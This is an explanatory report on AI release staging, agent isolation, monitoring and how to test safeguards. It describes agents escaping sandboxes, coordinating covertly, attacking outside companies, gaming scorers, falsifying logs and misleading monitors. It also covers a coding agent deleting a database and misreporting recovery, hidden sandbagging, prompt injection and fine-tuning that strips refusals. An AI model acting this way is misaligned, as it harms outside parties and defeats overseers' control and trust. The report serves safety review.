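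Observing real use also helps only if the developer is prepared to act on what it sees. Real use in 2022 showed that the chatbot was rude, but Microsoft expanded access anyway. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o misled the company because it measured whether users liked the model, which they did.

### "Staging is pointless once rivals have released"

This claim is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model. Someone planning a phishing campaign can download that model, so holding back a second one protects almost nobody and keeps it from people with legitimate uses. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2019 that determined people could copy a language model whether or not its maker published it.

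A similar argument came up during the 2026 export-control dispute. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the government that other leading models had the same flaw Amazon had found in Anthropic's. If they were right, taking only Anthropic's models offline left attackers with plenty of alternatives.

A broader version of the claim is about competition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe.

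A reviewer can start by checking whether the rival's model is equivalent. A hosted model with filters and account checks is not equivalent to published weights, even if it scores the same on benchmarks. The reviewer also has to compare the models on the particular hazard, because a rival may match a new model at writing but fall well short at hacking.

A harder problem for the claim is that staging also controls hazards other than misuse. Rivals' releases are almost irrelevant to faults in a developer's own model. Microsoft, for example, could not have learned from a rival's chatbot that Bing's would turn hostile in long conversations.

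Competition may justify moving faster overall, but it isn't evidence that any particular stage is useless. A two-week trial gives competitors little advantage. Companies also sometimes slow down despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI held back work on its next model, Astra, days after Anthropic had rejected a slowdown of its own on the grounds that its safeguards were already strong. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to go public at the time, when a delay is especially unwelcome.

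### "Internal use is not release"

The case for treating staff use differently is reasonable. A company knows its employees, can watch everything they do with a model and can switch the model off without breaking a customer's product. Hardly any employees want to build a weapon. Staff use also lets a developer find faults before the public does. If it first had to meet every condition of a public launch, the developer would have no smaller step to take before that launch.

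These points are mainly about malicious users and the number of people exposed. An agent can misbehave without a malicious user, and the harm it can do depends on what it can reach. Employees are likely to give it more access than customers would. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats the move to staff use as a major change in risk. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure.

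The effects can also reach outside the company. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model got around a restriction and posted its solution to a public programming contest. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. In July 2026, during another internal evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next section covers that incident.

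Developers' rules have only partly reflected this. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "Critical" level, the highest, needs safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI placed no model at that level until September 2026. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, one company said outside testers had finished their work only after its staff were using the model widely. Another said outsiders had completed tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before its staff were using the model widely.

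Staff use is more accurately treated as a release to a small group with unusually deep access. Some public safeguards, such as an age check, may then be unnecessary. But limiting what the model can reach and having someone watch what it does are more important at this step than at most later ones.

### What developers brought back in 2026

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Researchers with access had used it to find thousands of weaknesses in popular open-source software. Months later, the company released Fable 5, a model built on Mythos, with safeguards triggered by requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects.

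This restores OpenAI's approach to GPT-2, with two improvements. Anthropic hosts both models, so it could reverse each step, as the events of June showed. It also used the delay to add protections before releasing the model, whereas OpenAI in 2019 was mostly waiting to see whether anything bad happened.

One of Fable 5's safeguards also shows why users need to know about the limits on a model. Anthropic had designed the model to become less effective on requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Futurism reports that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. If the safeguard had stayed hidden, users could not have told a deliberate limit from an ordinary fault, and their reports would have been less useful for deciding on the next step.

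OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking, in a similar way in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and would offer its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before other defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses. Staging release by ability refines the old practice, but defenders outside the first group had to wait, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch.

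Later that month OpenAI called off the October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar described the launch as canceled, but the Associated Press called it a delay in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The difference matters to a reviewer because a delay implies that some result would allow the release to go ahead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment".

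The decision followed a rule OpenAI had announced after the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, that deception or unreliability could block a launch. They blocked this one even though the model was much better at completing tasks. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned against just training the model until it passes the tests it failed. OpenAI would also need evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that tests on single agents cannot always predict how a group of them will behave. A trial in which each tester runs one agent could miss problems that appear only in groups.

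The reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* go further than any of these decisions because they apply to models in general. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Not applicable, as this is the first stage |
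| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's training, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of whether it respects restrictions and how easily monitors can spot misbehavior |
| Public release | Customers | The model's training, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | Further safety tests, automated attacks and a look back at alerts from staff use; outside testing for the most capable models |

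The review before public release continues an old practice. A general requirement for review before staff use is mostly new, although OpenAI had run some tests before earlier internal deployments, including that of the long-running model. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check, arguing that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and feedback). OpenAI took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and described full safety cases as a goal it had not yet reached.

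OpenAI still runs the reviews itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and that a committee of its nonprofit foundation's board oversees the process. In September, Barez had asked for independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

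## Checking the claim that an AI agent can run without full isolation and monitoring

Reviews before each stage of release assume that a model stays in the environment where its developer put it. That assumption is least reliable for an agent, so its developer has to decide how much the agent can access and who will monitor it.

### Practices inherited from computer security

Engineers worked out how to run programs they don't fully trust long before there were AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, for example, gave the principle of least privilege its classic wording in 1975. Five of these practices matter most for agents:

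| Practice | What it requires | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A program gets only the access its task needs | Damage through access it never needed |
| Separate test and live systems | Developers try out changes on a copy | Mistakes that destroy customers' data |
| Confirmation | A person approves destructive actions first | Errors that nobody can undo |
| Isolation | The program runs in a sandbox | Damage to anything outside |
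| Independent monitoring | Something the program cannot alter records and checks its actions | Failures that go unnoticed |

The usual argument for relaxing isolation and monitoring is that an agent needs broad access to be useful. A coding agent has to install software to run most modern programs, and an email assistant has to open the mailbox to answer mail. Constant confirmation requests also stop working, because someone who has approved 50 harmless actions may not read the 51st. Unlike older programs, an agent also follows instructions in plain language, so the user can tell it what to leave alone.

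The point about access is true, but it only supports giving an agent the access its task needs. An agent that has to read a database does not need permission to delete it. The point about instructions is the one that claims an exemption, because it proposes instructing the agent instead of restricting its permissions. A program cannot delete a file without permission, but an agent that has permission can still delete the file after being told not to.

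### Replit's database and Brave's browser test

Replit is a service whose agent writes and runs code, often for people who don't program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was using it to build an app and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

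Lemkin's instruction was the main protection for those records, because the agent was working on the same database as the live app. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This barely limited the agent, which could still make any change to the development copy. So the product did not need broad access to live data to be useful. The most likely reason for the original design is that one database is simpler for beginners, but that is an inference.

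Browser agents are a harder case. An ordinary browser keeps websites apart, so that code on one site cannot read the user's email on another. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a browser, reported a weakness in Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. When a user asked Comet to summarize a page, a prompt injection hidden in the page could make Comet act in the user's other accounts. The barrier between websites still worked as designed, but it did not protect the user, because the agent could both read the page and use the accounts that were logged in.

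Brave had an interest in the result because it was building a competing assistant, but it published a demonstration. Perplexity can't solve the problem as neatly as Replit did, because much of what people want from a browser agent is carrying information between sites. Brave recommended substitutes, including treating everything on a web page as untrusted and asking the user before any sensitive action.

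### What OpenAI left out of its July 2026 tests

OpenAI relaxed old practices to make a measurement more accurate, whereas Replit and Perplexity did so to make a product more useful. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, the agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

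Agents combined previously unknown software flaws to get out of the test environment, onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model carried out most of the activity.

OpenAI ran the tests without production safeguards. In its first public account, on 21 July, it said it had left them out intentionally because it was measuring hacking ability and considered the environment isolated. It gave these reasons after the tests, although it describes such tests as routine.

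The wish to measure full ability is a good reason for removing some safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking, like a trained refusal, would hide what the model can do. But OpenAI gave this one reason for a whole group of safeguards, and it fits some much better than others:

| Missing safeguard | What it does for customers | Would it have spoiled the measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block dangerous hacking requests | Yes, because they would block the test itself |
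| Production instructions and tooling | Steer the model away from harmful or out-of-bounds actions | Possibly, if the model also held back from permitted attacks |
| Auto-review | Has a second model check risky actions before they run | Only if it blocked attacks on the assigned target |
| Reasoning monitors | Read the model's written reasoning and actions, and alert staff | No, as long as they only raise alerts |

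OpenAI reports that its reasoning monitors already covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. One practical objection to using them here is that a monitor might raise too many false alarms during a hacking test, where nearly everything looks like an attack. To be useful, it would have to raise an alert only when the agent attacked something other than its permitted target.

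With all four missing, OpenAI depended on isolation to contain the agents. It had tested the sandbox, which gave agents no direct internet access but let them install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Many test runs also used the same login for the service, contrary to the principle of least privilege, and the service was not designed to keep its users separate.

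Relying on isolation had a deeper problem, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws, and the barrier around it was itself software. The more capable a model was, the less OpenAI could count on the barrier. A developer running such a test can't assume that the model is unable to break out.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to discover that the isolation was failing:

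| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Runs continued, and the leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
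| 5 July | After the shared service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
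| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in |

A reviewer would most want to examine the decision to restart on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew the agents had used. That is a sensible response to an ordinary intruder, but here OpenAI was about to rerun the same system that had exploited those weaknesses. The research model had also undergone training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and they soon rebuilt the message board.

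Responders identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using one a month earlier. But OpenAI says the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident in early July, and it doesn't explain why neither finding reached them. It concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Staff may have come to see agents' odd behavior as normal in hacking tests, a pattern called normalization of deviance (discussed in a later section).

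The discovery on 19 July was partly luck. The alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. By then, Hugging Face had detected, contained and announced the break-in. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's network after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only from Hugging Face.

### What outside investigators found

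OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI found a few that refused. The models' training was therefore a poor substitute for the missing controls, at least once agents could encourage one another.

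The investigators also corrected OpenAI's statement of 21 July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read ExploitGym's published description and expected the scorer to check how each flag was obtained. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the simple cheat would have worked and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

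This detail weakens the case for running the test without monitoring. OpenAI had turned safeguards off to get an accurate measurement, but its scorer would have counted cheating as success. Someone reading the transcripts could have caught both the attack and the cheating, and catching the cheating would have made the measurement more accurate.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The messages may have been hard to predict in April, but the other two were features of the test. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more reasoning time than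 its customers can buy, and agents with more time were more likely to end up on the board.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in places, though only in small trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different records, and METR notes that the preparations for the falsification stayed visible. Anyone who relies on an agent's transcript for monitoring should find out whether the agent could have changed it.

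METR discloses limits on its independence. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they chose some of the wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

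METR's investigation supports much of OpenAI's account of what the agents did. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope, so METR did not check OpenAI's claims about what the missing safeguards would have done.

### What replaying the incident can show

OpenAI makes three such claims, all based on tests it ran after the incident.

OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model has the instructions and tooling that customers get, compared with the simpler setup OpenAI uses for research models.

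That is a very large effect for a safeguard that requires so little, and it probably reflects something real. But "can drop" describes a favorable result rather than an average, and OpenAI does not give the two rates or the number of runs. It calls the experiments preliminary, and it names ChatGPT's tooling in one passage and Codex's in another. It does not say which model it tested. By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the attack, and METR reports that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use that model. The comparison may therefore describe a less persistent one.

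Even if accurate, a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. Applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, it would have left about seven. The attack could have stopped there, since most agents joined because others already had. But the reduction could also have made little difference, because one agent that finds a way out can tell the others. Testing agents one at a time cannot show which outcome is more likely.

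The second claim is that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. Auto-review either blocks a risky action or asks a person about it, so it could have stopped some attacks as they happened. Replaying a recorded run shows which actions it would have flagged, but not what the agents would have tried next.

The third claim is about the reasoning monitors. OpenAI says that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may not be the system it had in July. While investigating, OpenAI made a monitor better at recognizing the behavior seen in this incident, so that monitor should be expected to catch this attack. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement went into the system it credits with the early alert.

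OpenAI also reports that the models were very open in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Agents that were less open about it would have been harder for the monitor to catch.

An early alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. People saw the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, but the tests were running on 7 July. A day is plenty of time to stop a test if the person who gets the alert has the authority to do so and expects to use it.

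OpenAI adds that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is true but unhelpful, because the classifiers would also have flagged the work the agents were permitted to do.

The replays are strong evidence that the missing safeguards were relevant even to a test with no customers. The safeguards did more than stop malicious users, much as the Therac-20's interlocks did more than guard against hardware faults. But the replays cannot show whether any one safeguard would have prevented the attack, how often it would interrupt legitimate tests, or how it would perform against a new attack.

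### Anthropic's test with an open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in this review, in which models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of outside organizations. All three took place in a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organizations Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

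These models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Both companies mistakenly believed the models were isolated, and neither had decided to do without isolation.

What a reviewer should check depends on whether a barrier is missing or may be too weak. OpenAI had a barrier, so the question was whether it was strong enough for these models. Anthropic's barrier was missing, which a simple attempt to reach an outside website before the test might have revealed. In August 2026, Anthropic came across more transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident from that January.

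Like OpenAI, however, Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the classifiers and monitoring that customers' versions have, to measure their underlying ability. The company writes that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The evaluation was not contained, and nobody had verified that it was. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, one of several changes described in a later section.

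In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew the stronger part of that claim, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently assuming the company was part of the exercise.

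Anthropic then replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with small changes. Under the original conditions, the model acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A direct message from the people running the test, saying that access was prohibited, cut it to zero. A clear instruction can therefore greatly reduce this behavior, but the original prompt didn't say which systems were off limits. The statement "you have no internet access" describes the environment without forbidding anything, so it doesn't help once it turns out to be wrong.

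The Replit agent did something Lemkin had told it not to do. Instructions make a harmful action less likely, sometimes much less likely, but only limits on the agent's permissions can rule it out.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, and published some unflattering results:

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, which blocks risky actions before they run | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
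| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed the incident | Would have caught it | Would have caught it, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which persuaded the monitor, also an AI model. When Anthropic hid this reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. OpenAI's monitors apparently did well because the agents' reasoning was explicit, while Anthropic's did badly because the reasoning was misleading. A developer that plans to rely on such monitoring should test it with and without the reasoning.

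Blocking an action did not always end an attempt either. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, while Opus 4.7 usually stopped pursuing the real target. Anthropic saw only simple attempts to get around the blocks and thinks the blocks would mostly have held. Replaying the recorded actions alone would not show how a model responds to a block.

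In a third kind of case, the tester leaves the connection open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents internet access and turns off some safety filters to learn what a criminal could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during one such test, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Anthropic says the model was Mythos 5. A tester may need a live connection to get a realistic result, but then it can't use isolation to justify leaving out the other safeguards.

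### How much isolation an agent needs

Strong isolation can justify giving an agent a lot of freedom inside it. Suppose a coding agent works in a disposable sandbox, on a copy of the data, with no passwords and no network connection. Asking a person to confirm each deletion would add almost no protection, because the agent can't delete anything that matters. A developer could reasonably drop that step, as long as a person reviews the finished code before it leaves the sandbox.

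A browser agent, by contrast, has to work on live websites with the user's own accounts, so it depends much more on narrow permissions, confirmation and monitoring. A developer who also drops confirmation because users find it tiresome has to show that narrow permissions and monitoring can replace it. If the problem is that people approve requests without reading them, asking only about payments, deletions and messages to strangers might fix that while giving up less protection.

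A reviewer checking a claim that an agent is isolated should ask for a list of everything the agent can reach, and everything those things can reach in turn. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that had it. The list should also include other agents. OpenAI meant its test agents to work separately, but much of what they achieved came from pooling their discoveries.

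The developer should also allow for the model being better at hacking than expected. In an ordinary product test, a well-built sandbox may be enough. In a test of hacking ability, the developer should assume that the agent may get through any single barrier and ask what would happen in the next hour. When this happened at OpenAI in July, several days passed before anyone there noticed. An alert on any contact with an outside system, sent to someone told to stop the run before investigating, would not have interfered with measuring hacking ability.

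## Measuring safety with and without the safeguard

A developer who claims an exemption from a safeguard is predicting that harm will stay about as rare without it. The developer can check this by running the same tasks with the safeguard on and off. A fairly small test can prove the prediction wrong, but confirming it takes far more trials.

### Designing the comparison

A claim that an agent doesn't need a second model to review its commands should include a number, so that a test can show whether it is false. For example, the developer could claim that without the reviewer, the agent will delete something outside its project in fewer than one task in 10,000. (The figure is invented, and the right one depends on what the agent could delete.) The developer should write the limit down before the first run, because a team that has already seen three deletions will be tempted to decide that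 three is acceptable.

Test runs with and without the safeguard should otherwise be identical. If a developer compares last year's filtered model with this year's unfiltered one, improvements in the model can hide the effect of removing the filter. The system should have the tools it will have in real use, and the tasks should last as long as real ones. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, evaded restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had missed.

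Testers need to report results for ordinary and hostile requests separately, because an average of the two mostly reflects how many of each they included. Ordinary requests show how often the system causes harm by accident and how often the safeguard interferes with legitimate use. Testers need hostile requests to find out whether the remaining layers of protection work when someone is trying to get past them.

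The developer should report the number of runs and the failure rate both with and without the safeguard. Cutting failures from 2% to 1% prevents 10,000 times as many as cutting them from two in a million to one in a million, though both halve the rate. OpenAI reported a 100-fold drop in attacks on outside systems but gave neither rate. The runs without the safeguard are the most likely to hurt somebody, so they need the strongest isolation.

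### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n tasks without the safeguard and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, each task has a 1 − p chance of going well, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is

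p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a service that handles 5 million relevant requests a day, it gives these results:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 5 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But someone who has seen only 3,000 trials without a failure cannot tell a system that never fails from one that fails thousands of times a day. One failure in the test raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, which for 3,000 trials means almost 8,000 failures a day.

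A with-and-without comparison can mislead in the same way. Even if a safeguard prevents thousands of failures a day, 3,000 trials with it on and another 3,000 with it off may all be clean, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. A test can measure what a safeguard does only if it includes tasks hard enough that the system sometimes fails without it.

Concentrating on hard cases also gives a tighter bound from the same number of trials. Suppose only one request in 1,000 could cause harm. If 3,000 trials of such requests pass without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1% of those requests, or one in a million of all requests. The tighter bound depends on knowing which requests are dangerous and how common they are. People can be confident about that and still be wrong, as the Therac-25's designers were when they left software errors out of their calculation.

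### Why the true bound is often weaker

The formula assumes independent trials, but testers often reuse material. Someone could get 3,000 trials by writing 30 requests and rewording each 100 times. If the system treats every rewording alike, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Repeating a prompt has a similar effect. A test with 9,000 prompts and four answers to each is equivalent to between 9,000 and 36,000 independent trials, depending on how much the four answers vary.

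The bound is also weaker against attackers, because it applies to requests drawn from the same mix as the test, and attackers look for requests the test left out. Even someone guessing at random has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts against a system that fails 0.1% of the time, by the same equation. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, needs far fewer attempts, and can share whatever works.

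For hostile inputs, the effort needed to break the system is more informative than a failure rate. Red-teamers who attacked the GPT-5.3-Codex filter found one universal jailbreak for roughly every 590 hours of work. A developer who wants to remove a safeguard layer could repeat the test without that layer and measure how far the hours per jailbreak fall.

### Do refusals survive fine-tuning?

Developers may assume that a fine-tuned model keeps the original model's protections. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, tested what happens when someone deliberately trains those protections away. One of the four models tested was a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had published. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI,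 Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune.

The researchers trained each model on 3,000 to 5,000 examples that included answers to harmful requests, and added a jailbreak phrase to the prompts. For GPT-4o and Claude, only 100 of the 5,000 examples were harmful. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. Before the training, the models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

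This was an attack, so it does not show what happens when a bank fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters. A developer who makes a claim about that kind of training needs to test the model before and after it. But the experiment does show that developers can't rely on trained refusals alone when users control the training. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks on the three companies' models, though not more sophisticated attacks. People who download a model's weights, such as R1's, can run it without the filter, just as they can run Stable Diffusion without its optional checker.

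The team also tried about a dozen ready-made jailbreaks without fine-tuning. R1 seemed somewhat less resistant than the other models, which counts against the idea that models need less protection if they reason before answering.

The experiment also shows why people should read some of the answers themselves. One version of R1 scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but its answers had become much worse and it had stopped reasoning. The automated grader rated it more dangerous than the version the team chose to report.

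### Do refusals survive web access and tools?

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests may stop refusing them once it can search the web. Yu and Papakyriakopoulos (2025), in *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, gave this effect its name, and Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, reported a fuller version of the experiment. They gave five models the same requests with no outside information, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the open web. They also tested versions of four of the models from which someone had removed the refusals. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, the models refused this often:

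| Model | No access | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with a safety instruction | Refusals removed, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral 0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | Not tested |

Web access cut refusals by 18 to 29 percentage points in all five models. The margins of error are 4 to 12 points, so small differences between models mean little. An instruction to consider ethics and safety reversed most of the drop in three models and none of it in the other two.

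The researchers also say that agents with web access often behave less safely than models without refusals. This claim fits some of their social bias tests better than it fits these results, in which every model with web access still refused more often than its version without refusals.

In further tests on Llama, retrieving a single document lowered refusals, and retrieving more made little extra difference. Better search results did not restore refusals to their original level. Yet on 250 harmless prompts, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between Llama with and without web access, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have concluded that the chatbot's protections had carried over.

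The comparison could not fully explain the loss, because turning a chatbot into an agent adds new instructions and tool descriptions as well as documents. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes in *Tool Specifications Matter*. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

To find the cause, they measured a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusal. They compared 400 harmful requests with harmless versions of the same requests, using some pairs to identify the pattern and the rest to test it. The scores below give the chance that a harmful request triggers the pattern more strongly than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second, third and fourth rows each add something to the row above.

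| What the model receives | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, as in a chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| A description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool descriptions in a structured, code-like format | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |

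Most of the loss came from the format of the tool descriptions. Replacing their words with nonsense while keeping the format helped little, and a chat prompt padded to the same length did not cause a comparable loss. The format may have this effect because training has taught models to associate it with taking action.

Pan and colleagues used this finding to design a fix. They had the model judge each request with the tools described in plain text, and passed only approved requests to the normal agent. Across four models, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, and the success rate of prompt injections fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. The agents still failed to refuse about three harmful requests in ten.

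Most of the models in these two studies are small, and the strongest current ones may lose less protection. Yu and colleagues found that larger versions of Gemma, up to 27 billion parameters, were generally safer but still became less safe when used as agents. Results also vary widely between models. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of openly harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any. A developer who says that a chatbot's refusals will protect an agent therefore has to test the agent itself.

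### How Waymo removed the driver

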